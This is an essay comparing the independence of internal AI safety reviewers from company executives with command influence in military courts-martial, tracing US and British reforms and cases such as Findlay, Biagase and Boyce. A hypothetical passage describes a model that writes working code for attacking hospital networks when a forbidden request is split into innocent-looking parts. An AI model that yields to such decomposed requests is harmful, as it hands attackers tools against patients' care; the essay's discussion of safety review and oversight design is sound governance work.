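# Keeping AI safety review independent of company leadership: lessons from command influence in military courts

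## The common problem: reviewers who work for the people they review

Internal safety reviewers judge whether an AI company may go on training a model, let its own staff use it, or release it to the public. Most of them are company employees. They test the model, write down what could go wrong, and advise on what to do about it. They report, through one or more managers, to the executives who want to release the model. When the tests go badly, reviewers have to tell the people who decide their next raise.

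Armed forces have had this problem for much longer. A court-martial is a military trial of a service member. Traditionally, the commander who sent the case to trial also chose the people who decided it, from among officers under his command. Military lawyers use the term "command influence" for pressure from superiors on the people who decide, argue or testify in a case. Article 37 of the American military code now forbids it. Canada and India have also tried to make military justice independent of the chain of command, with uneven results.

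The analogy between courts-martial and AI safety review is useful for testing designs. If a protection failed to free an army captain from his general's wishes, it deserves some suspicion when a company offers it to a safety team. Nobody appears to have published this comparison before. The closest work is Caputo (2024), *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, which uses bodies such as the Federal Reserve as a model. The Federal Reserve's leaders serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. But those leaders start out at some distance from the president, while the officers on a court-martial sat in the middle of the hierarchy they were supposed to ignore, as a company's safety staff do.

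### How a classic court-martial worked

In *Why Did Congress Amend the Articles of War after World War II?*, Borch (2024) describes the system that American soldiers complained about when they came home. The commander decided who would stand trial, appointed both the prosecutor and the defence counsel, and selected the officers who served as judge and jury. These officers were his subordinates and depended on him for pay, promotion and living quarters. He then decided whether to approve their verdict and sentence. A commander in this role is usually called the convening authority.

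Britain kept much the same design into the 1990s, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Findlay v. the United Kingdom* (1997) describes in detail how it worked. In July 1990 Alexander Findlay, a lance-sergeant in the Scots Guards, drank heavily, threatened soldiers of his own unit with a pistol and fired twice, hitting only a television set. The general commanding London District was the convening authority. He sent Findlay for trial on eight charges and appointed the prosecuting officers and an officer to assist Findlay's solicitor. He also named two of the court's five members, including the president, a colonel on the London District staff. The other three were appointed by their own commanding officers, but one of them was a major whose performance the general reported on. All five members ranked below the general, and none had legal training.

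Findlay pleaded guilty to seven charges. The court sentenced him to two years in prison, reduced him to the rank of guardsman and dismissed him from the army, and gave no reasons. The same general was also the confirming officer, whose approval the sentence needed to take effect, and he upheld it.

The members of such a court knew what the general wanted without being told. He had already decided that the evidence justified a trial, and an acquittal, unlike a conviction, implied that he had been wrong. The result came back to him for approval, and army regulations let him send the members his comments on the proceedings in a separate note, outside the trial record. He could also affect their careers, and he did not have to choose them for another court.

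Sometimes commanders did hint at the result they wanted. In 1946 a committee of lawyers led by Arthur Vanderbilt examined the American army's justice system for the Secretary of War. Borch recounts that the committee learned of court members who "were given to understand" that their general expected the maximum punishment whenever they convicted. The general could reduce a sentence but not raise it, so a maximum sentence from the court let him set the actual punishment himself.

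The European Court did not require Findlay to show that anyone had pressured his judges. It looked at their rank, their place in the general's chain of command, and the general's powers to dissolve the court-martial and alter its sentence, and held that Findlay had good objective reason to doubt the court-martial's independence. Neither the members' oath nor the presence of a legal adviser, who had no vote and advised them in private, was enough to remove that doubt. The ruling establishes that nobody could rely on the verdict, but it does not show that the verdict was wrong. The Court refused to compensate Findlay for lost earnings because it could not say what a properly independent court would have done, and the British government saw no reason to think he would have avoided prison.

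### Safety review inside an AI company

An AI model goes through review more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has separate safeguards for research, internal use and outside release. Review is also moving earlier, into training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards.

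The work begins with evaluations, which are set tasks that measure whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a protected network. Red teams probe the model more freely, trying to find its dangerous abilities and failures before others do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds expert consultation and outside evaluators to the evidence, and calls the conclusion that a model has or has not crossed a danger threshold "a holistic judgment". Because the conclusion is a judgment, it matters more who employs the reviewer than it would if the answer were simply a number.

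Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which governs the Claude models, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

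A chief executive who wants to launch a model also heads the hierarchy in which the reviewers make their careers, and usually makes the final decision on their work. Caputo found that at OpenAI in 2024 the chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board, that its membership changed yearly, and that the company's framework listed no protection against removal. The board relied on that group for the information it would need to resist the chief executive. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, describes how this can go wrong even if nobody conspires. The head of research may benefit professionally from releasing a model, and so may play down its risks to directors who work part-time and rely on what management shows them.

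Reporting lines can also change. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI preparedness team*, and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now separately responsible for these subjects. Constantin worries that no single team has an overview of all the risks any more.

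None of this proves that the reviews come out wrong, and some of them plainly bite. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's own evaluations put its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed there, and that this required stronger safeguards. That is a costly finding for a company to make about its own product. (It is also, admittedly, one that advertises how capable the product is.)

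Executives have a lot to lose from delay. A model that ships late starts earning revenue later. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing for OpenAI's new controls at 20% during development, and predicted thinner margins and longer waits between releases. Rivals also keep working in the meantime, and OpenAI said its own pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Delay also looks bad to investors. When Caputo wrote, OpenAI was trying to raise $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, and a company raising money on those terms does not want to announce that its next model is held up.

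Executives may also believe that delaying a release is more dangerous than going ahead. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Someone who holds that view can push for a release with a clear conscience. Many of the commanders the Vanderbilt committee studied similarly thought it was their duty to interfere with courts-martial to maintain discipline. Any protection for reviewers has to work even against people who act in good faith.

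### Six questions about any reviewer

In *Findlay*, the European Court of Human Rights judged a tribunal's independence by how its members were appointed, how long they served, what protected them from outside pressure and whether it looked independent. For people who review their own employer's products, these tests lead to six questions.

1. Who appoints the reviewers? Whoever chooses them can choose people who seldom object.
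2. Who can remove them? Reviewers who may lose their posts over a finding will weigh the finding against the post.
3. Who sets their pay and promotion? A poor rating six months later can punish a finding that nobody ever mentions.
4. Who controls their information and time? Reviewers cannot report a fault in a version they never saw, or confirm in two days what takes two weeks.
5. Who can overrule them, and how openly? An executive who can set a finding aside in silence pays nothing for doing so.
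6. What follows when someone shows interference? If nothing does, the rule against it protects only those who were never under pressure.

In a hypothetical case, a tester discovers seven days before an announced launch that the new model will write working code for attacking hospital networks if the forbidden request is split into innocent-looking parts. The method works about four times in ten, and a fix would probably take a month. Nobody has told the tester to keep quiet.

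If the head of the launch picked this tester and will pick the team for the next model, the tester may well run more checks first, hoping the problem goes away. A tester appointed by somebody else has less reason to wait and can write it up that evening. The wording of the report depends on who can remove the tester. A tester who could be transferred to another project on Monday softens "do not release" to "some residual risk in multi-part requests", while one who has a fixed term and can be removed only for stated causes can keep the blunt version. Pay has a similar effect, but more slowly. If a tester's annual rating comes from a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, the tester might mention the fault in a chat message but leave it out of the formal assessment, where somebody would have to respond to it.

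The tester has found the fault in last week's version and needs the final version and computing time to show that it is still there. If the product team controls both and offers two days of access, the tester can honestly report only an unconfirmed problem in an old version. Guaranteed access would let the tester spend the week measuring the fault.

How hard the tester then argues depends on who can dismiss the finding and what dismissing it requires. If the head of the launch can do it informally, the tester has little reason to put extra work into the details. If it takes a signed explanation to the board, the tester writes for the directors and explains how often the attack works and what it could do to a hospital. A manager may also suggest leaving the finding out of the summary. The tester will report that suggestion only if there is a safe place to take it and earlier complaints had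 some effect. Anthropic, for example, promises staff a choice of recipients, anonymity if they want it, and a board member among the recipients when the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. A tester with no such route probably drops the finding from the summary. The tester has not lied at any point, but the decision-maker learns of the fault late and in a softened, half-confirmed form, if at all.

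### Direction and interference

Executives cannot keep out of safety review, because someone has to decide which risks the company will accept, how much it will spend on testing, and whether to ship. A chief executive who sets a rule that no model may give a novice real help with a known pathogen is directing the work. A chief executive who reads the tester's report, disagrees, and releases the model anyway with the reasons on record is also directing the work, because others can still read the finding. Interference starts when a superior tries to control the finding itself by asking for a lower severity rating, having the test repeated until the model passes, or moving the tester elsewhere because of the result.

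Britain drew a line of this kind in the Armed Forces Act 1996, which Parliament passed while Findlay's case was pending. The Act abolished the convening officer. Senior officers still have a say in which cases go forward, but they no longer control how a trial ends. As the European Court of Human Rights summarised the new rules, a senior officer decides whether to deal with a case summarily, drop it or refer it to military prosecutors, and then has no further part in it. The prosecutors choose the charges. Separate officials select the members of the court and may not choose officers under that senior officer's command.

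A company can do something similar by setting a rule before it knows whom the rule will hurt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a policy for alerts raised by automated monitoring during training. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run at once. Management made the policy, and the staff on duty apply it. Restarting the run is a separate decision, and the pressure would probably shift to that.

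Anthropic's procedure gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final word on development and release plans, which is direction. It also gives them the final word on whether the risk assessment is adequate, which is a judgment on the reviewers' own work and closer to the general confirming a sentence. The board and the trust receive the internal feedback along with the report, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted text. This is a partial safeguard, because an executive who pressed reviewers to change a finding would have a fair number of potential witnesses.

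A workable test is whether the executive would have given the same instruction without knowing the result. A cut to the testing budget in the annual plan passes this test. The same cut made a week after a bad finding probably fails it, as does raising a risk limit after a model has crossed it. Launch dates are harder to judge, because an executive who sets one before anyone knows how long the tests will take has not interfered with any finding, but may still have determined which faults the testers will have time to find.

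## United States: how commanders shaped verdicts and what Congress changed

On 23 August 1917 a false rumour reached an army camp near Houston, Texas, that white police officers had killed a Black soldier. Between 100 and 150 Black soldiers seized rifles and ammunition and headed for the city. Fifteen white civilians and four soldiers died in the violence. Borch traces the American reform of courts-martial back to the trial that followed. Sixty-three men shared one defence counsel, who was not a lawyer. The court convicted 58 of them, sentenced thirteen to death and sent 41 to prison for life. The general in charge of the army's Southern Department then ordered the executions without telling Washington. The condemned men learned their fate on 9 December, and the army hanged them two days later, before they could ask anyone for mercy. Nor could they appeal, because the Articles of War, the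 army's criminal code since 1775, provided no court to appeal to. (In 2023 the army set the convictions aside.)

### The dispute over review

The hangings outraged Brigadier General Samuel Ansell. He was standing in as judge advocate general, the army's chief lawyer, while Major General Enoch Crowder, who normally held the post, ran the draft. Ansell wanted the office to have the power to revise the verdicts and sentences of serious courts-martial. Crowder thought it should only give advice, because lawyers far from the fighting should not be able to bind a commander in the field. They also disagreed about what a court-martial was. Ansell complained that the orthodox view held courts-martial to be "simply the right hand of a military commander".

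Ansell and Crowder had already clashed over soldiers at Fort Bliss, Texas, who received sentences of ten to twenty-five years for refusing to drill (Goldberg, 2021, *Congressional Influence on Military Justice*). Ansell tried to set the sentences aside, and Crowder told the Secretary of War that Ansell had no power to do so. But after Houston, Ansell won an order that no death sentence be carried out until the army's lawyers had ruled on its legality.

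Then two more death sentences arrived from France. Both soldiers were under nineteen. One had fallen asleep on duty, and the other, Private Olen Ledoyen, had refused to go to drill. Ledoyen told the court he had nearly frozen the day before and was too stiff to move. General Pershing, who commanded the American forces in France, asked President Wilson to confirm both sentences, and Crowder seemed inclined to support him. Ansell leaked the cases to the press and got them to Wilson through a congressman. Wilson spared both men. One later died in action and the other was wounded twice.

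In 1920 Congress adopted only a few of Ansell's proposals for new legislation, after bitter opposition from Crowder and the War Department. Boards of army lawyers would now review the most serious sentences, but the judge advocate general could ask the president to overrule the boards. Each general court-martial, the highest level of military trial, gained a "law member" to rule on legal questions, but the other members could outvote him on everything except the admissibility of evidence. The commander still chose the court, the prosecutor and the defence counsel.

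In March 1919, during this campaign, the army reduced Ansell to lieutenant colonel. The Secretary of War said this had nothing to do with Ansell's criticism, and there was an innocent explanation, since almost every officer was losing his temporary wartime rank. George Marshall, the future five-star general, dropped from colonel to captain. Ansell and some members of Congress did not believe the Secretary, and Ansell resigned. It is hard to see how anyone could have settled the matter, because a reprisal can look the same as an ordinary personnel decision.

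### Pressure during the Second World War

Most Americans could ignore military justice while the army was small. During the Second World War it grew from 190,000 people to more than eight million. Borch counts 1.7 million courts-martial, a third of all criminal cases tried in the United States in those years, while Goldberg puts the number at two million. Most cases concerned minor offences, but 45,000 service members were still in prison when the war ended, according to Andrew Effron, a military appeals judge, in the Air Force Judge Advocate General School's *The Reporter* (2000). Millions of veterans came home knowing how the system worked, and many wrote to Congress.

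The Vanderbilt committee of 1946 collected accounts of how commanders got the results they wanted. One lieutenant general told the committee that he had written a "stinging letter of rebuke" to court members who gave a deserter five years instead of the twenty-five he wanted. The letter came too late to change that sentence, but any officer who heard about it knew to punish the next deserter more harshly. Ernest Gibson, a wartime officer who became governor of Vermont, said on national radio in 1949 that commanding generals had told their courts in advance exactly which verdict or sentence they wanted. Other guests on the programme opposed radical reform, but none of them denied his claim.

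Superiors could also punish the defence. In 1943 Lieutenant Sidney Shapiro, a lawyer, was defending a soldier accused of assaulting a girl with intent to rape her. Shapiro doubted that the witnesses could recognise the attacker, so he put a different man in the defendant's place. The witnesses identified the impostor as the attacker. The court, also fooled, stopped the trial, had the real defendant brought in and convicted him.

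A few days later, at 12:40 p.m., the army served charges on Shapiro himself and told him that his trial would begin at 2:00 in a courtroom 35 to 40 miles away. He had to find his own counsel and transportation. The convening authority refused him the lawyer he asked for because that lawyer was going to prosecute him. Two officers without legal training defended him instead. The court denied their request for a seven-day delay, and by 5:30 it had convicted Shapiro and sentenced him to dismissal. An army review board upheld the result, reasoning that his trick had been dishonest, which it arguably was. In 1947 a civilian court, the Court of Claims, declared the conviction void and wrote that "a more flagrant case of military despotism would be hard to imagine".

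The Vanderbilt committee thought that courts-martial almost never convicted the innocent and seldom acquitted the guilty. It found the harm from command pressure mainly in the sentences, which were "sometimes fantastically" severe. A clemency board had already reduced 27,500 sentences, 85 percent of those it reviewed. The committee was convinced that commanders had deliberately tried to influence their courts "in many instances", but nobody counted them. Any count would have missed the courts that correctly guessed what their general wanted, because they would have left no trace.

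### The reforms of 1948 and 1950

Congress first acted in 1948. The House had passed a bill by Representative Charles Elston to amend the Articles of War, but it stalled in the Senate until Senator James Kem attached it to a peacetime conscription bill. Kem argued that if Congress had time to take young men from their homes, it had time to give them fair trials. The Secretary of Defense wanted more study, but the Senate adopted the amendment by a margin of five votes.

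The Elston Act limited the commander's control over courts-martial. He could no longer assign a trained prosecutor to a case in which the defence counsel had no legal education, or send a case to a general court-martial without an investigation at which the accused had counsel. The act also prohibited unlawful command influence and let enlisted defendants demand that enlisted soldiers make up at least a third of the court. Ansell had proposed this one-third rule, along with courts of at most eight members and a two-thirds vote to convict. Under his proposal, a court of eight would have at least three enlisted members, and the five officers could not convict without the vote of at least one of them. The rule's flaw was that the commander still chose the enlisted members as well as the officers.

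The Elston Act did not cover the navy, so the Secretary of Defense asked Edmund Morgan, a Harvard law professor who had worked for Ansell in 1917, to draft a single code for all the services. Congress enacted it in 1950 as the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

Morgan's code removed the law member from the jury room. Law members had retired with the court to deliberate and vote, and nobody recorded what they said there. Morgan told Congress of reports, which he would not vouch for, that some law members explained the law to their colleagues and then added, "but you fellows don't have to follow it". The law officer who replaced them had no vote and gave all instructions on the record, where an appeal court could read them. The code also stopped the judge advocate general from asking the president to overrule the review boards, and it placed a Court of Military Appeals with three civilian judges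 above those boards. For the first time, people outside the services could reverse a court-martial on appeal. Army and air force leaders objected that civilians did not understand military discipline. Ansell had wanted such judges to serve for life, but Congress did not give them life terms.

Article 37 of the code forbade commanders to pressure the court or its lawyers, and Article 98 made a knowing violation a crime. But Congress left commanders in control of the courts. Goldberg describes the code as a compromise that prohibited the worst uses of that control. Arthur Farmer, who spoke for a veterans' lawyers' association, told a House subcommittee in 1949 that the basic reform was missing, because court members and counsel would still depend on the commander for "their efficiency ratings, their promotions, their duties, and their leaves".

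Farmer soon looked right. The rules issued in 1951 allowed a commander to give court members general instruction before a trial. *Unlawful Command Influence* (Bower, 1987) describes how one officer used this rule in *United States v. Littrice*. Just before the trial, the unit's executive officer, acting for the absent commander, called the members together. He reminded them that a higher authority would review their decision, read from a headquarters letter about keeping thieves in the service, and said that inadequate sentences harmed the services' image. He then told them that their performance on the court would be reflected in their efficiency reports, the ratings on which promotion depended. In another case decided the same day in 1953, a convening authority had told at least three members that an earlier court's sentence was too light, and at least one of them understood this as an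 instruction about the verdict. The new civilian court threw out both convictions.

### Judges, ratings and defence counsel

The Military Justice Act of 1968 addressed the threat made in *Littrice* by prohibiting anyone writing a performance report from considering how an officer had served as a member of a court-martial. It also required lectures to be general and purely instructional, and the separate rule that had encouraged them was removed from the manual the following year. The act replaced the law officer with a military judge, who belonged to a judiciary outside the local command and could not be rated by the convening authority. Defendants gained the right to choose trial by the judge alone, which let them avoid the commander's panel.

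Defence lawyers had to wait longer for independence. In many places they still worked for the local command, and soldiers doubted their loyalty. In December 1973, after a six-month trial in one region, Major General Harold Vague, the air force's top lawyer, signed a letter setting up a worldwide system of independent defence counsel. The other services later followed. Vague credited part of the system's success to commanders' wholehearted support. However, because the protection was created by letter, it could presumably be withdrawn the same way.

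### What Article 37 forbids and permits

The current text of Article 37, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, contains three main prohibitions. A commanding officer may not censure, reprimand or admonish a court, its members, its judge or its lawyers over a verdict, a sentence or anything else they do in the proceedings. This covers the stinging letter of 1946. A commanding officer also may not deter a witness from testifying or from helping investigators. Finally, nobody subject to the military code may try to coerce a court, or to influence its verdict or sentence "by any unauthorized means". Even a failed attempt breaks this rule. The rule also protects the officers who decide whether to send a case to trial and those who review it later.

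The ban on ratings covers every document used to decide a person's promotion, assignment or retention. It also bars superiors from giving lawyers lower ratings for defending a client zealously.

A general can still lawfully tell a whole division that theft is ruining its readiness, as long as the general does not call for a particular verdict or sentence or talk about a particular accused. Courses on military justice are allowed if they only teach how it works. A senior commander may discuss with a junior one what to consider in deciding whether to prosecute, and the junior may ask for advice, but the senior may not dictate the decision in a specific case. The senior may instead take over the decision and make it personally. The advantage is that a general who wants a different outcome has to take responsibility for it. The same rule would suit a chief executive who disagrees with a safety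 team's rating.

Article 37 has weak spots. A rating officer who resents an acquittal can find fault with something else, and the motive is hard to prove. Since 2019, courts can overturn a verdict or sentence for a violation only if it materially prejudiced the accused's substantial rights. Goldberg also points out that the article is aimed at military personnel and barely covers civilian officials such as the Secretary of Defense, who are not explicitly subject to the code, though courts have sometimes applied the rule to them.

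### What commanders lost in 2021, and what they kept

Until recently commanders also decided whom to prosecute. Robert Fricke, a Marine Corps lawyer, argued against this in *I'll Decide What Cases to Prosecute and You Decide What Infantry Tactics* (1999). He wanted a "military district attorney" outside the chain of command to decide which cases went to the two higher levels of court-martial. Commanders would keep control of minor punishments and summary courts, the lowest level.

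Congress limited commanders' control over prosecutions in December 2021, after years of argument about how the services handled sexual assault. It created special trial counsel, experienced military prosecutors who decide whether to bring charges for certain serious offences, including murder, rape and sexual assault, kidnapping, domestic violence and stalking. Their decision to send a case to trial binds the commander. The general or admiral who heads each service's special trial counsel office reports to the civilian secretary of that service, with no commander in between. The system applies to offences committed after 27 December 2023.

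Commanders still decide what to do about most other offences, from desertion to disobedience, and can still impose minor punishments without a trial. Most importantly, they convene the courts and appoint the members, even in cases that a special trial counsel has sent to trial. Article 25 requires them to choose the people they consider best qualified, based on criteria such as training, experience and judicial temperament. These criteria are reasonable, but it would be hard to show that a commander had misapplied one.

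Congress has begun to reduce commanders' power to choose court members. In December 2022 it directed that members of courts convened from late 2024 onwards be chosen at random from qualified personnel, as far as practicable, under rules issued by the president. The older selection criteria remain in force, and the convening authority still formally appoints the members. Random selection makes it harder to pick a reliable friend for a particular trial. But it does little to stop the command from shaping the pool if the command decides who is qualified and who is too busy to serve, and those drawn will still go back to work for the same commander. The American system has made slower and smaller changes to who votes on the verdict than to who prosecutes and who presides.

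### The case for command control

Defenders of command control, who have never thought of themselves as defending unfair trials, believe that courts-martial exist to make soldiers obey orders under fire and that commanders need the power to punish disobedience. In 1919 the legal scholar John Wigmore told the Maryland bar that the prime object of a military organisation was "Victory, not Justice". Dwight Eisenhower similarly told New York lawyers in 1948 that the army "was never set up to ensure justice".

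The stronger part of the argument is that the commander answers for the mission and for the lives of everyone in the unit, and the prosecutor does not. Fricke, who disagreed, expected the objections that the commander knows the soldiers and is best placed to make the right call, that outside prosecutors might not work during deployments, and that nobody would restrain an overeager prosecutor. Speed also matters because a unit about to go into combat cannot wait long for a lawyer elsewhere to decide what to do with a thief. Thomas Bruton, the air force's top lawyer in the early 1980s, said in *The Reporter* that he did not want a system "run by lawyers for lawyers" and that he wanted people who were punished to know that a commander had done it. Goldberg also cites Thomas Spoehr, a retired general, who argues that commanders send more cases to trial than lawyers would.

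These are decent reasons for letting commanders investigate, bring charges and punish small offences quickly. They are much weaker reasons for letting the same person choose the jury, because soldiers who think a trial is fixed do not become more obedient. In 1947 a navy panel considered command control essential to discipline, but held that once a case went to trial it "ceases to be a mere disciplinary matter" and command control should end. The Vanderbilt committee called the belief that courts should carry out the commander's will "completely wrong and subversive of morale".

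### The dismissals of 2025

The reforms moved control of much of the system from local commanders to the services' own lawyers. The judge advocates general head the corps that supply military judges and defence counsel, and special trial counsel answer to the service secretaries. These changes protect courts from local commanders but leave them more dependent on the judge advocates general and the secretaries.

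In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer, the top uniformed lawyers of the army and the air force. *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025) reported that the navy's top lawyer had already left and that the admiral filling in remained, though some accounts mention three dismissals. Hegseth said he did not want "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*, he also said he wanted lawyers who give "sound constitutional advice".

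Earlier events make that explanation for Berger's dismissal harder to accept without reservation, though a cabinet member is entitled to advisers he trusts and a lawyer can be obstructive. The Independent reported two earlier occasions when Berger was either told to "stop meddling" or ignored in favour of the Pentagon's civilian lawyers. ABC17 News reported that a week before the dismissal, a right-wing social media account accused Berger of violating Hegseth's policy against diversity programmes. The army publicly denied the accusation.

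American law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with the independent legal advice that these lawyers give to the service secretaries, but it did not keep the lawyers in their posts. Nobody has shown that the dismissals changed the result of a court-martial, and they repealed none of the reforms made since 1948. But every military lawyer could see that the two most senior ones had been dismissed. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law*, warned that lawyers in tactical units were in any case badly placed to stop misuse of the military.

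Later that year, the government fired an army reservist who was serving as a temporary immigration judge and had granted asylum at a high rate (Goodman, 2025, *Military lawyer swiftly fired after defying Trump deportation push*). The administration had approved the temporary transfer of more than 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department for this work. Article 37 does not cover immigration courts, which are not courts-martial. The reservist was doing a judge's work without a judge's security of tenure, so his superiors could remove him when they wanted.

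In March 2026 Hegseth ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the services' legal offices, with changes due within six months. Defense One's *Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* (2026) describes a memo that suggested leaving military justice and operational law with uniformed lawyers and moving much other work to the civilian general counsels, who are political appointees. Aaron Brynildson, a former military lawyer who now teaches law, agreed that the two groups needed clearer responsibilities. That could be true even if, as a Pentagon legal insider suspected, the purpose was to send more decisions to lawyers more responsive to the politicians who chose them.

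Congress has so far chosen to study the use of military lawyers in civilian jobs rather than stop it. In June 2026 Republican lawmakers removed a proposed limit on the practice (Novelly, 2026, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*). A bipartisan provision in the annual defence bill would have Congress's audit office examine how the practice affects readiness and morale (Novelly, 2026, *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs*). The Senate also advanced a measure to investigate how the administration used roughly 600 military lawyers as immigration judges and prosecutors (Ioanes, 2026, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*).

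## United States: how courts detect and remedy command influence

A ban on pressuring courts-martial helps a defendant only if someone can prove that the pressure happened. The people best placed to prove it usually depend on the officers they would have to accuse. In one army case, a court-martial convicted a soldier named Schloff of abusive sexual contact. As the court members began to deliberate, the senior colonel told them that the army could not look soft on sexual assault and asked how the Chief of Staff's emphasis on the subject should affect their decision. *The Canary in the Military Justice Mineshaft* (Visger, 2020) reports that this came out only because another member later gave a sworn statement against two higher-ranking officers. The army's appeals court then reversed the conviction.

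Most influence of this kind is never stated. Before 2021, Congress was threatening to take sexual assault cases away from commanders, and the service chiefs were trying to show that this was unnecessary. When Brigadier General Jeffrey Sinclair offered to plead guilty in such a case, his accuser's lawyer wrote that accepting the offer would strengthen those who wanted to remove these prosecutions from the army. The general deciding on the offer rejected it, partly because of the letter. The military judge ruled that this was unlawful command influence and gave the decision to another commander. If the general had had the same thought without reading it in a letter, the judge would have had no evidence of it.

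In 2017 many military lawyers told a Defense Department panel that commanders felt pressure to send sexual assault cases to trial regardless of merit. One commander said he passed every such case up to the next general because he had to "do something immediately" or see his career suffer. These accounts are decent evidence of a general climate, but they do little to help a single defendant, because courts require facts that link the influence to the defendant's own trial. They have long held that influence "in the air" is not enough.

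### The Biagase test

The civilian appeals court created in 1950, now called the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, eases this difficulty by placing most of the burden of proof on the government. It set out the full test in *United States v. Biagase* (1999).

The defence goes first. It must produce "some evidence" of facts that would amount to unlawful command influence if they were true, and show that those facts could make this particular trial unfair. A bare accusation or a guess will not do, but the threshold is low. The burden then passes to the government, which must prove one of three things beyond a reasonable doubt:

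1. The alleged events did not happen.
2. They happened, but they were not unlawful command influence.
3. They were unlawful command influence, but they will not harm the trial or, on appeal, did not affect the verdict or sentence.

This standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, is the same one the prosecution must meet to convict someone of a crime. In *Biagase* the government asked for a lower one, "clear and positive" evidence. The court refused because it had treated command influence as a constitutional error since 1986. Putting the burden on the government also makes practical sense, since it can find out what a colonel said at a meeting far more easily than a lance corporal's lawyer can.

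A trial judge who skips the second stage risks reversal on appeal. In *U.S. v. Harvey* (2006), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces reversed the lower court's decision because the trial judge had neither looked properly into signs of influence nor made the government rebut them.

### A confession read out to the company

Keith Biagase, a Marine lance corporal, confessed to joining a group that beat and robbed strangers for fun. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, his company commander then gave the first sergeant a copy of the confession with the name blacked out, and told him to make it known that the command would not tolerate such behaviour. The commander quoted from the confession at a company formation and said he was appalled. The first sergeant also spoke about it, and copies circulated in the section where Biagase worked. The Marines there knew whose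 confession it was because Biagase was already in custody.

Biagase's lawyer argued that all this had scared off potential character witnesses. The main evidence came from Lance Corporal Calloway, whom Biagase had trained. Calloway had hesitated to help because he worried that his leave might be cancelled or that his superiors might think he wanted to be like Biagase. Nobody had threatened Calloway. The trial judge doubted that this was enough but treated the issue as raised, which shifted the burden of proof to the government.

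The government did not dispute the facts. It argued instead that no unlawful influence had occurred, and the trial judge agreed, although he applied a lower standard of proof that the appeals court later rejected. The appeals court did not decide whether unlawful influence had occurred, because it found the government had proved that any such influence had no effect on the case.

The trial judge was largely responsible for this. He ordered Biagase's superiors to testify about what they had said, then told them in open court that they had come "carelessly close" to compromising the trial. He barred the first sergeant from taking part in rating anyone who testified for Biagase, and required a written justification if any of those witnesses received a lower rating than before. He also offered to order any frightened witness to appear. Four noncommissioned officers testified warmly for Biagase,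 including a master sergeant who had lectured a formation about the crime. The defence could not name anyone who had refused to testify. The conviction stood, as did the fifteen-year sentence, more than half of which was suspended.

These orders are a good model because they dealt with the fear before it could affect the trial. But they did not cover all of it. Calloway worried about leave and about what people would think of him, and the orders protected only his ratings. The defence never called him as a character witness, and the record does not explain why. Judge Sullivan agreed with the result but thought that influence was "not only in the air but on the ground" and that his colleagues were too timid to admit it had occurred.

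### Apparent influence: a general told to retire

Under *Biagase* the government could win by proving that the influence had no effect. For a few years the doctrine of apparent influence limited that defence. Apparent influence is conduct that would make an informed outsider doubt a trial's fairness, even if nobody shows an effect on the outcome. The leading case is *United States v. Boyce* (2017), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

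Lieutenant General Craig Franklin commanded the Third Air Force and was its convening authority. In February 2013 he set aside a lieutenant colonel's conviction for sexual assault, against his own lawyer's advice. The decision infuriated senators. In September he declined to send another sexual assault case to trial, this one against an airman named Wright. The air force moved the case to a different commander, who sent it to trial, and the court acquitted Wright.

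On 27 December 2013 the air force's Chief of Staff telephoned Franklin and told him that the new Secretary of the Air Force had lost confidence in him. Franklin could retire at a lower rank or wait for her to remove him. Three hours later he chose to retire. On the same day he received the file of Airman Rodney Boyce, whom two people had accused of abuse. Ten days later Franklin sent Boyce to trial, and the court convicted Boyce of rape and assault.

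All five appeal judges agreed that there was no actual influence. There was physical evidence against Boyce, and every subordinate commander had recommended a trial, so any other general would probably have ordered one. The court still reversed the conviction, by three votes to two. It asked whether "an objective, disinterested observer" who knew all the facts would have significant doubt about the trial's fairness, and decided that such a person would. The Secretary had probably never heard of Boyce, but the majority considered the effect of her conduct, not what she knew or intended.

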